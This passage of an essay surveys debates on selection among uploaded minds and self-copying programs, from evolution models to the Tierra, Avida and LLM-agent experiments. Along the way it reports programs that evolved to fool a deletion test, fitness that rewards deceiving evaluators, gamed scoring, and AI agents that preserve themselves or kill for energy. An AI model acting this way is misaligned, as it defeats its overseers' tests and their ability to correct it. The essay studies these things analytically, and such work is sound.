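In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) models evolution by design, in which AI systems write their own successors. In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are random and roughly reversible, so a population can return to an earlier state. In Harris's model, each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree and designs the next programs along its branch, and the population never returns to an earlier point.

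In the model, f_m is the fitness of program m, meaning the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n at step t, before scaling the total to 100%, then

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

In words, each program's descendants grow according to its fitness and are divided among the successors it designs.

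Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, even though programs would presumably try to improve on themselves. The tree might be a single chain of programs, each worse than the last, in which case fitness would fall towards zero. A quantity he calls the lineage exponent determines long-run success. It is the geometric mean growth factor of all of a program's descendants over an unlimited number of steps, so a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1.2 and 0.9 has an exponent of √(1.2 × 0.9), or about 1.04. A mediocre program can therefore beat an excellent one in the long run if it designs much better successors.

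Fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. First, fitness must have an upper limit. Second, every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Harris calls this η-locking. Locked copies then take over the population.

For example, if the limit is 1.10 and η is 10%, locked copies of a program near the limit multiply by almost 1.10 per step. An unlocked program that is just as fit loses at least 10% of its offspring to the locked group, so it leaves at most 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 unlocked offspring per step, too few to keep up with the locked copies.

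Both assumptions are necessary for this argument. Without an upper limit, new programs can keep appearing that are so much fitter than their predecessors that they swamp all the locked copies made so far. If a large share of each newcomer's offspring are duds, the population can then contain many duds at every step. Replacing locking with the weaker assumption that each program has at least a probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself doesn't guarantee convergence either, because average fitness can then go up and down forever.

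Some of this carries over to uploads that edit themselves. They would also make large, deliberate changes, and whoever paid for the hardware would decide which versions to run. A saved state that an operator restarts repeatedly is nearly a locked copy, so the theorem gives some support to the idea that fixed minds would win. It suggests that if each new version has some chance of being frozen and rerun indefinitely, and there is a limit to how productive a version can be, frozen versions close to that limit will take over.

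But a program's fitness in the model never changes, whatever else is running. An upload's fitness would change constantly, because wages fall as similar workers multiply, and demand shifts between skills. Harris says the model leaves out strategic interaction between lineages, communication, and the merging of programs. All three invasion tests above depend on competition between lineages or on changing conditions, so we can't use the theorem to predict their results.

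Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the population's fitness, not its character. Harris notes that the population can keep changing after its fitness has settled. If a version that dreads deletion and a version that doesn't care are equally productive, the theorem doesn't predict which would be more common.

Harris also supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the humans who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under the same assumptions as before, selection then maximises both. This would be a problem for uploads if owners interviewed copies and multiplied those that seemed calm about deletion, because a terrified copy that was a good actor would do as well as one that really didn't mind.

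The paper also describes a biological effect called "survival of the flattest", which matters when uploads change by accident. Suppose a brilliant lineage grows by a factor of 1.09 per round, but small errors ruin 5% of its copies each time. A duller lineage grows by a factor of 1.06, and the same errors ruin only 1% of its copies. After these losses, the growth factors are about 1.036 and 1.049, so the duller lineage wins. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Among uploads, it would favour minds that still work fairly well after their goals or moods have shifted a little. Tolerating change in this way is different from preventing it.

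### Why an upload era might be brief

Even a trait that no rival upload could displace would last only as long as uploads did. In his 1994 article, Hanson writes that the upload era would end when human-level artificial intelligence became available at a competitive hardware cost, or when people understood the brain well enough to modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of a mind. He finds it particularly hard to say anything about what would happen after that.

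In a later talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the era of uploads might last a year or two before something else replaced it. He bases this on past growth rates. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and it now doubles about every 15 years. If the pattern continues, the next era's economy would double roughly every month. This extrapolates from only three eras, and the trend doesn't show that uploads would cause the next one.

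Even a year or two would give the uploads one or two thousand years of experience if they typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to MIT IDE's interview. Whether selection would have time to work depends on whether the pace of copying is set by the uploads' time or by calendar time. The ten founder lineages needed 200 rounds to produce a clear winner. If a round takes a week of the uploads' own time, 200 rounds would take less than a day and a half of calendar time. But if each round takes a calendar week because somebody has to build the hardware, they would take nearly four years, and the era would end before a clear winner emerged.

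Anna Salamon argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so a world of uploads would lead either to such AI or to a lasting halt in research. Copies of a single upload might also take over, through economic competition or hacking, and then perhaps invent powerful AI themselves. The states Salamon calls stable are totalitarianism, human extinction, and an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled, none of which is an equilibrium among competing uploads.

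This argument is persuasive if uploaded researchers are free to work on AI and have enough hardware. Their speed alone would make a large difference. Salamon gives the example of a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its researchers a thousand times faster than humans, so they have four thousand years to work. She hopes they would spend that time making AI safe, but they could also use it to build AI sooner.

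Uploads might also end the era by upgrading themselves. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that uploads would be no more aligned with each other than people are, and that self-improvement would become a winner-takes-all race. An upload with an IQ of 1,000 would still be at the mercy of a ruthless one with an IQ of 10,000. He doubts that anyone could build a stable society out of rapidly self-enhancing humans unless a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload enforced the law. If one upload did win such a race, competition could stop after very few rounds. The winner's attitude to death would then shape the future because it upgraded fastest, rather than because generations of copying had favoured that attitude.

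*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum discussion, hypothesizes that emulations which have changed enough are a different kind of brain-like software rather than uploads, and that something more productive would appear almost as soon as the first emulations did. If so, any traits that eventually stabilized would belong to minds that had little in common with any dead person.

A competitive upload economy might also never begin. Hanson's scenario requires uploads to arrive before human-level AI, but the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that human-level AI will come first. It estimates that an emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while running at no more than about five times human speed. Those costs could fall a long way, but the memo concludes that emulations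 are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work.

Every upload lineage fails the invasion test when the rare rival is cheap AI, whatever its members fear or want. Uploads might still exist, but they would depend on savings, charity or people who wanted their company. The number of copies of a dead novelist would then depend on how many readers would pay for one, and her fear of death would matter only if it affected how much they liked her.

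## Strategic reasoning on whether agents could steer or stop the selection

Uploaded people would know about natural selection. If they disliked how competition was changing them, they could try to redirect or stop the selection, and so could their owners and governments. Bostrom's 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, examines what that would take. It starts with two scenarios in which nobody intervenes and things go badly.

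### What competition might take away

In one scenario, people upload and copy themselves, and researchers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module and stops doing arithmetic itself. Then it rents a module for language, and eventually one that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The result could be a rich and brilliant economy in which nobody is conscious.

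Bostrom thinks the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, for example if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it was trained alongside. But he sees no good reason to count on it.

An upload could outsource the self-protection that fear of death motivates. If a rented module paid the hardware bills and kept the backups, the upload would keep running whether or not it feared death. The module could do this for a million clients without fearing anything itself. In this scenario, some of the behaviour that fear produces would survive without the fear.

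In the other scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. People like jokes, games, dancing and friendship because liking them helped our ancestors, but these tastes might not help uploads. The fittest life might be endless dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom points out that human tastes are already poorly adapted to our present circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but hardly any men do this. Selection has not had time to change these tastes, but it could act much faster on uploads, since a copy has no childhood and an upload population might double in days.

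The same reasoning applies to the fear of death. It evolved in animals that had one body each, so the fact that we have it is weak evidence that selection would preserve it in minds with backups.

Supporting uploads generously wouldn't remove the selection pressure unless somebody also limited copying. Suppose a government promises every upload enough hardware to live on, at an initial cost of 0.1% of the economy's output. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson's extrapolation suggests, and the number of uploads doubles every week, keeping the promise would take all of the output after about 13 weeks.

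Bostrom doubts some people's hope that art and play would survive as signals, the way a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. Having an auditor inspect an upload's mind directly, if that were possible, would also take fewer resources than a display. And many signals that use up resources are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonial destruction of property to show wealth.

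He also distinguishes two ways a type of mind can lose. It can die out because its rivals take everything it has, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards zero. The claim that uploads would evolve to fear death is about shares. Even if that claim were completely wrong, minds terrified of death could outnumber the people alive today while making up a tiny fraction of a vast population.

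### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it

One remedy would be to stop undesirable types of mind from arising. Checking each copy against the original before running it would catch nearly all copying errors. But Bostrom thinks new types would still appear through learning, new ideas and new combinations of modules, and that preventing this might require an unchanging society in which nobody may experiment. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make as many copies of themselves as possible, and there's no decent way to remove them from the population.

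The remaining option is to change what makes a type successful. Suppose a business built from rented modules reviews 12 contracts per machine per day, and an upload who does her own thinking reviews 10. A 20% tax on the modular business's income leaves it with the revenue from 9.6 reviews, so she can compete again. A government could likewise tax jobs that end in deletion, to protect copies that fear it. Bostrom only wants to make sure that the kinds of mind we value can survive somewhere. He would not apply this method everywhere, because unfeeling but productive machines could make everyone else richer.

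However, a country with this tax has a less productive economy than a country without it. If the two economies start at the same size, and the taxed one grows by 3% per round while the other grows by 5%, the taxing country has about 2% of the combined total after 200 rounds. Selection now acts among states instead of among individuals. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside rivals.

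A singleton could be a dictatorship, but Bostrom also counts a democratic world state, a stable alliance of great powers, and even a shared moral code with some way of enforcing itself. This makes his conclusion less drastic than it sounds but harder to disprove, since almost any arrangement that worked worldwide would qualify. He presents the argument as conditional, because we don't know that competition would go badly by default, and a singleton might bring about a permanent global tyranny.

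Under a singleton, the traits of uploads would depend on policy. If the law favoured fearful copies, they could remain common for a million years. In the terms introduced earlier, that population would be durable but not uninvadable. Policy might also fix the uploads' goals. For a singleton that spreads through space, Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and requiring them to pass this desire on to their offspring.

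He also describes a gentler way to protect goals. Before modifying itself, an upload could make a "safety pact" that gives someone it trusts, perhaps an unmodified copy of itself, the power to undo the change within a set period. This would block changes the earlier self would have rejected and allow those it would have welcomed.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future. Two of them, a world government and strong coordination among many parties, roughly match Bostrom's singleton. The third, which Karnofsky also mentions, is that defence is easier than attack, so rulers can tax efficient businesses as heavily as they like and survive. Their states would still lose in Bostrom's other sense, by becoming a shrinking share of a growing civilisation, but their citizens might not care much.

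Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen to live that way. Farming spread because farmland fed more people, who could then win fights over territory. The paper also gives a lower bound on the probability that something similar will happen again, provided that competition is bound to win if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no defensive advantage. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there's no world government, and a 60% chance of no defensive advantage if there's neither. Then the probability is at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%. Those numbers are invented, but you would have to be quite confident about at least one condition to get a lower bound close to zero.

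### Building a singleton out of copies

Shulman thinks a singleton could be easier to build with superorganisms, which are groups of copies that accept deletion for the group's aims. Police and soldiers today have loyalties of their own, but a government of uploads could find one person it trusted and staff the whole army, police force and civil service with regularly reset copies of that person. According to Shulman, there might be one such official for every other resident.

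He applies the same method to treaties between states that distrust each other. Each state contributes copies from its own lineage to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and everyone can examine the data going in. Any member can independently alert the world to a violation. The team's outgoing messages are short and public, so nobody can hide a code in them. The members then return to a state saved before the inspection, so they forget everything else they saw. A country could therefore let foreign inspectors see its most sensitive secrets with little fear that they would use them in an attack. If enough states join, the scheme becomes a singleton.

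The copies on such a team would have stable goals but couldn't be very attached to their own continuation, since the scheme relies on erasing what they have experienced. So the institution that might stop selection would need officials who keep fixed goals but lack the fear of death that the original claim also predicts.

The main danger is that a state could enforce almost anything this way. Shulman says the same officials could uphold a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. He also worries that if competition runs for a while before anyone builds a singleton, the population that builds it may already have values we would find inhuman. He suggests choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads carefully, because they would have the most influence over what followed.

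A government of identical officials also has a weakness that ordinary governments don't. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that an attacker with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it to find a psychological vulnerability, then exploit that vulnerability in all of its copies. For example, a lie that works on one of a million identical police officers should work on the rest. Teams that mix lineages provide some protection, because the attacker has to find a weakness in each one.

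### Limiting copying without a world state

People sometimes manage shared resources without a powerful central authority. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and moved along one spot each day. They did all the monitoring themselves. States have also cooperated globally to phase down the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

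Uploads could try to share out hardware in a similar way, but cheating would be harder to spot. A fisher can see a rival's boat in the wrong place, whereas an illegal copy might be one program among billions in a private data centre. Cheating might also be much more profitable. A treaty has the best chance when everyone agrees on what it forbids, inspectors can easily recognise violations, and breaking it brings little profit. A ban on unlicensed copying could perhaps meet the first condition, but a ban on breeding out a valued quality, such as the ability to enjoy life, would have trouble meeting all three, because people would first have to agree on how to measure enjoyment.

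But enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Most countries tolerate some crime and step in when there is too much of it. Whether this would work for copies depends on how quickly the violators multiply. If an illegal type of copy has reached 1% of the population and grows 1% faster per round than everyone else, it needs about 460 more rounds to become a majority. At one round a week, the authorities have almost nine years to act. If it doubles every round while the rest of the population doesn't grow, they have less than seven weeks.

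Bostrom and Shulman propose regulating the reproduction of digital minds, although they offer their proposals very tentatively. One reason is voting. If a party can copy a loyal supporter once a day, and each copy is also copied daily, it gains over a million voters in 20 days. A society has to regulate such copying or give up "one person, one vote". They also want to prevent firms from creating minds that wouldn't have good lives, and argue that this would require monitoring privately owned computers. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories.

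Competition seems to favour compliance, since employers would want copies that agree to almost anything, including their own deletion. Bostrom and Shulman say that consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds in this situation, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. A law against this would have to limit copies that do not complain, which is unusual for a labour protection and would probably make the law hard to campaign for.

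They also think society will need unusually stable institutions. If uploads run 1,000 times faster than humans and have one revolution per century of their own time, a biological human would live through one about every five weeks. But they warn against making permanent choices early, especially choices that remove the will to reverse them.

A legal cap on the number of copies per lineage could keep the lineages' shares constant. Selection could still act within each lineage, on which copies keep running, but whether uploads feared death would depend mostly on who had been uploaded. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of reserving a share of future resources for past generations, since someone might benefit the dead by building replicas of them. A dead person would then be entitled to copies, whether or not those copies could earn a living.

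### Whether foresight makes fear unnecessary

Competition may not favor some ultimate goals over others among agents who plan far enough ahead, though most of these proposals assume it does. *Should we expect the future to be good* replies to a 2013 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the future will be good. The relevant part of the argument concerns what selection can act on.

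An upload who wants to relieve poverty for the next thousand years has to earn money, keep backups, defend her property and make more copies, just as one who wants only to go on existing does. She can't help anyone if richer lineages push her out. The two will therefore behave in much the same way for as long as the competition lasts. Because selection acts on behaviour, it would do little to favour one over the other.

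An upload could work out that being destroyed would leave it without descendants, so it would have a reason to avoid destruction even if it didn't fear death for its own sake. Animals can't reason backwards from a distant result in this way. A mouse doesn't work out that being eaten would leave it without grandchildren, and mice evolved an aversion to cats instead.

Selection should favour patience in such agents. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and each earn a return of 5% per round. One spends four percentage points of that on present pleasures and reinvests the rest, while the other spends only one. After 100 rounds the patient lineage has about 95% of their combined wealth, whether it is saving for charity or for a monument to its founder.

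This argument undermines the idea that selection would instil a fear of death. But it supports the idea that goals would stay fixed, because growing is useful to a patient altruist only if her copies are still altruists when they spend the money.

Real uploads would be less consistent than this, because they would be copies of people, and people who sincerely want to live to 90 put off going to the doctor. A fear that acts immediately might keep such a person safer than a plan would. But fear seems a poor substitute for automatic backups, and it would bring all the refusals and compensation payments that make fearful copies expensive to employ.

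### Where margins are thin

The argument from foresight works best when an agent can put off everything it cares about until the competition is over. Storing a goal takes almost no space, so a lineage that only has to remember what it wants gives up practically nothing. The argument is weaker for aims that use resources in every round. The table compares lineages that have such aims with an otherwise identical lineage that uses no resources on them.

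| Growth given up per round | Relative size after 200 rounds | Relative size after 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 1.8% | effectively 0 |

So the outcome depends on both the size of the disadvantage and how long the competition lasts. Agents can't keep spreading through space forever, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach. A tiny disadvantage may therefore never add up to much, but a 2% disadvantage is fatal within 200 rounds.

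An aim such as building a hospital can wait until the competition is over, but giving one's copies free evenings uses resources while they compete. Fear of being ended can't wait either, because a copy facing deletion tonight has to object now. Fear of lineage extinction is compatible with almost any long-term plan and often helps it. Thin margins therefore strengthen the earlier economic conclusion that competition would work against copies' fear of being ended and favour caution about lineage extinction.

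Competition also threatens fixed goals, because it could force uploads to accept the risky alterations that worry Shulman. Suppose an upload is offered a series of upgrades, each with a 10% risk of changing her goals, and her competitors are installing all of them. After 20 upgrades, the chance that her original goals have survived is about 12%. She might foresee this and still have no better option, since refusing the upgrades would ruin her lineage and her goals with it. Foresight helps only if she can persuade her competitors to refuse them too, which is again a problem of coordination.

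*Should we expect the future to be good* is sceptical for a different reason. It doubts that people with our values would have disproportionate influence over the future, or that they would succeed in making it go well even if they did. These are objections to optimism, but they don't restore the case for fear of death, which needs selection to favour that motive over the many others that would lead to the same behaviour.

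### Natural selection or breeding

A similar disagreement exists about artificial intelligence. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will decide which AI systems spread, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. In his example, an AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second tends to make more money and other companies copy it. He also expects many successful agents to preserve themselves, because they can't achieve their goals if somebody switches them off. Even his pessimistic account doesn't need a fear of death, since these agents would preserve themselves as a means to other goals.

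In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but say we can infer very little from this about which traits will spread. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. When animals escape and choose their own mates, they go feral, and blind selection resumes. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

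The reply has limits, some of which Boudry and Friederich state themselves. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

Part of Boudry and Friederich's case also applies poorly to uploads. Hendrycks worries that an AI system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to want to do this, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. That is a fair point about a machine built from scratch, but an upload would start with whatever selfishness and fear the original person had. It would also know, from experiences such as job interviews, how to present itself well to people who are selecting. A breeder of uploads would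 therefore face from the start the problem of hidden selfishness that Boudry and Friederich consider unproven for AI.

### Who controls the copying

If a firm owns its uploads and decides which ones to copy, domestication is the better description. The owner's choice is limited, because a firm that selects for charm when customers want cheap contracts will go bankrupt. Customer demand then determines which uploads are copied, though customers may know nothing about this and might be horrified if they did.

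Uploads who own themselves are feral by the biologists' test, since they control their own reproduction, but their evolution need not be blind. Boudry and Friederich expect that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own development, and an uploaded lawyer deciding whether to make another copy would be doing this on a small scale. However, she plans only for her own lineage. When she and thousands of others copy themselves because it pays, wages fall to a level that none of them wanted. Nobody plans the overall result, even though each step involves foresight, and farming spread the same way in Assadi's account. Hendrycks's description therefore fits self-owned uploads better than firm-owned ones, unless the self-owned uploads agree on limits.

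Many cases would fall in between. An upload who borrowed money for her hardware might be legally free while her lender decided whether she could afford another copy. Boudry and Friederich see house cats as being in a similar position, noting that many people regard them as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

An upload could also move from one group to the other. Suppose a firm has spent years copying only workers who accept deletion, and one who doesn't escapes and finds machines to run on. The firm no longer chooses which of her descendants get copied. They will do well if they find hardware, avoid detection and make more copies before somebody shuts them down, and a strong wish not to be deleted might be quite useful for that.

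## Experiments with self-copying programs and AI agents

No experiment has used uploads, so nobody knows how an escaped upload's descendants would behave. The nearest evidence comes from simpler things that multiply by copying, such as strands of RNA, short computer programs and AI agents. RNA and programs can go through many generations quickly, but they have no minds. AI agents built on language models can plan and talk somewhat like people, but these abilities come mostly from human writing, not from generations of selection. None of them owns anything the way an uploaded lawyer might own her hardware.

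### RNA with nothing to do but multiply

The oldest of these experiments used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Normally, its RNA has to carry the instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed those requirements by putting the RNA in a test tube with the finished enzyme and a supply of chemical building blocks. They let it copy for 20 minutes, then moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a fresh tube and started again.

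They made 74 such transfers and gradually cut the copying time from 20 minutes to 5. Strands that took a long time to copy were less likely to be finished when the team drew the next sample, so quickly copied strands became more common. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was producing new strands 15 times as fast as the original, partly because they were shorter. The tube made RNA only 2.6 times as fast by weight, but each strand was 17% of the original length, and 2.6 / 0.17 is about 15.

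Some later accounts describe a much greater loss. *Viruses and Evolution*, a review article, says the RNA went from 4,217 units to 218, a loss of 95%. The 83% loss in the original paper would leave about 700 units. The RNA got shorter in both versions.

Kaj Sotala uses the experiment in his essay *Technology will destroy human nature*. He argues that organisms keep only the traits that their environment selects for, so a species of fish that moves into a dark cave eventually loses its sight. People still have friendships, stories and separate minds partly because they can't merge their brains, rewrite their desires or copy their best workers. Technology might remove all these limits. If minds could be copied, Sotala thinks selection would favour whoever was best at getting hardware for more copies, and would eventually remove traits that didn't help with that. People might also give up some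 traits themselves. Someone might edit their brain to feel slightly happier, and then find the next edit easier to accept. Sotala doubts that Bostrom's singleton would prevent any of this.

The essay doesn't discuss fear of death, but its reasoning suggests that copies with backups could lose their fear of being ended once it was no longer useful, as cave fish lost their eyes. The essay also gives reason to doubt that goals would stay fixed, since Sotala expects the eventual winners to be minds that most of us wouldn't recognise as human.

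However, uploads would be more constrained than the RNA was, because most of them would have to earn a living. Even the RNA had to keep the sequence by which the enzyme recognises what to copy. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the final strands still had this sequence after losing all three of their genes. An upload would similarly have to keep whatever persuades somebody to pay for another copy of it. That could include much of a human personality if, for example, customers like a lawyer who is patient and makes jokes.

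Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, isolated different RNA variants under different conditions. In another experiment, Spiegelman's group added ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders the copying, and the RNA became more resistant to it within 25 transfers. These experiments support the idea that selection removes traits it doesn't favor, but they don't show whether selection in an upload economy would favor fear.

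*Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, attributes the RNA's rapid evolution to the enzyme's high error rate. This further weakens the analogy, since it makes Yudkowsky's objection about exact copying a bigger problem for uploads than it was for the RNA. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, however, that the RNA didn't copy itself but relied on the enzyme. An upload would be similar, because it would also depend on copying machinery that somebody else might control.

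### Tierra and its parasites

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He released it into memory that held about 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such programs. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time.

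Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray had to design a more tolerant language, with only 32 instructions, to get useful variation. He also made the simulated processors slightly unreliable so that some copies differed from their parents. Safety was another reason to use a simulated computer, because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might be very hard to eradicate.

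At first the results resembled Spiegelman's. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware periodical, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some larger programs also appeared, including one of over 23,000 instructions, but they quickly went extinct.

Some programs in Tierra then evolved into parasites, which had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's. They could do this because a program couldn't overwrite its neighbour's memory but could run the instructions stored there. A typical parasite had 45 instructions, so if copying time is proportional to length, it could copy itself in 56% of the time that the 80-instruction ancestor needed. But it had to find a host first. If each failed search wastes as much time as a parasite takes to copy itself, parasites multiply faster than hosts only while more than 56%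 of their searches succeed. As parasites become common, hosts become scarce and more searches fail, so the parasites lose their advantage. When Ray ran hosts and parasites together without mutation, their numbers rose and fell in cycles.

With mutation switched on, one kind of program after another took over. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that hosts became immune to the parasites, and then new parasites got around the immunity. Next came hyper-parasites, which made parasites copy the hyper-parasites' code instead of their own, and drove the parasites extinct. This left communities of nearly identical programs. Some of these evolved to reproduce only in cooperating groups, which cheats then invaded.

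This is some of the best experimental evidence against the fourth part of the claim, that the process would end in a stable equilibrium. No type in this sequence resisted invasion for long, because each successful type created an opening for another that could exploit it. The last step also resembles a superorganism member who refuses deletion and starts making copies. But Tierra had no monitors and no official saved state, both of which could make a group of uploads much harder to invade.

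The turnover didn't continue indefinitely either. Systems like Tierra tend to eventually stop producing anything new, so a much longer run might have looked more settled.

Tierra is also relevant to whether goals would stay fixed, though only as a loose parallel, because its programs had no goals to protect. Immunity protected a program from being used by others but not from mutation. Selection favoured resistance to exploitation without favouring resistance to change in general, as we would expect from the earlier distinction between refusing other people's edits and never changing one's mind.

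### Avida, where programs are paid for work

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown developed a related system, Avida, in 1993. Each Avida program copies itself one instruction at a time into a new block of memory, and occasional copying errors produce mutations. Unlike Tierra, Avida can give a program extra processor time for useful work, such as adding two numbers, so programs that do the work run and reproduce faster. This makes Avida a little more like an economy of uploads that spend their wages on copies, although the experimenter sets the rewards and no program can save or invest.

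Researchers have used Avida to study networks of competing and cooperating programs. In one set-up, parasites live inside hosts and take some of their processor time, but a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same tasks. Hosts that perform different tasks escape infection and spread, which then favours parasites that perform those tasks. In other set-ups, two types of program benefit each other, with one acting as the plant and the other as the pollinator.

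Researchers have also studied predators in Avida. A program that acquires an attack instruction by mutation can kill a neighbour and gain resources for reproduction. Selection then favours prey whose behaviour keeps them from being eaten.

In Avida, selection favours prey that avoid predators, even though a program that gets eaten may have exact duplicates elsewhere, as an upload might. This is because the predator keeps the resources, which leaves the victim's lineage smaller. When an employer deletes a tired surgeon and starts a rested copy of her on the same machine, her lineage loses only a few hours of experience. We should therefore expect selection to favour uploads that resist being ended when a rival would get their hardware, but this selection should be much weaker or absent when the hardware goes back to the same lineage. Even where resistance evolves, it need not involve fear,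 since Avida's prey avoid predators without being able to feel any.

### The programs that stopped copying when tested

The most striking Avida result happened by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among first-hand stories from researchers who work with evolving programs.

Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. The programs could improve by doing tasks that made them reproduce faster or by becoming more robust to harmful mutations. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop reproduction from getting faster. Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population.

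Reproduction rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, then began to rise. He noticed that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, but in the main environment they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

This could happen without any program knowing that it was in a test. The system deleted a program if a mutation simply made it faster. But it kept a program if a mutation happened to make copying depend on the inputs, so that the program stalled on the ones used in the test. Its descendants could then accumulate improvements that worked only on other inputs, because these had no effect on what the test measured.

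Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose because the programs now did the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test by not doing it. The system tested programs only when a mutation occurred, so once a mutant passed, its exact copies were not tested. If ten mutants of this kind arise, the chance that the test catches all of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

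The programs looked like an animal playing dead in front of a predator, but they had no fear of deletion and no goal of avoiding it. This weakens the second part of the claim. Even if copies that avoid deletion become more common, they may not fear death, because selection can produce the behaviour without the motive.

Tests of uploads could run into the same problem. Shulman's plan is to test one snapshot and trust its later copies, much as Ofria treated a program's pass as covering all its exact duplicates. Ofria's eventual solution suggests that owners would learn more by watching how a lineage behaves over time in its ordinary work.

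In other stories in the collection, programs were selected by a score that an experimenter chose, which is closer to how an owner would select uploads. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty software and kept the versions that passed the most tests. When it was used to repair a list-sorting program, the test checked only whether the output was in order. The system produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In another case, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program then received a perfect score. Similarly, owners who copied uploads for seeming calm about deletion could end up with uploads that only seemed calm.

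We can't infer from these stories how often such things happen. The organisers asked for surprising cases and chose the best of 90 submissions, so they left out experiments that went as planned.

### Survival behaviour learned from human text

In Avida, survival behaviour came from selection. Language models could behave in similar ways instead because they learned from text written by people who didn't want to die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight models into a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving took 2 units of energy and staying put took 1. An agent gained 50 units by reaching an energy source, could use 150 to produce an offspring, and died if it ran out of energy. The instructions didn't tell agents to survive or reproduce. When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway,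 and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Each could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. The researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the share of trials in which each behaviour occurred.

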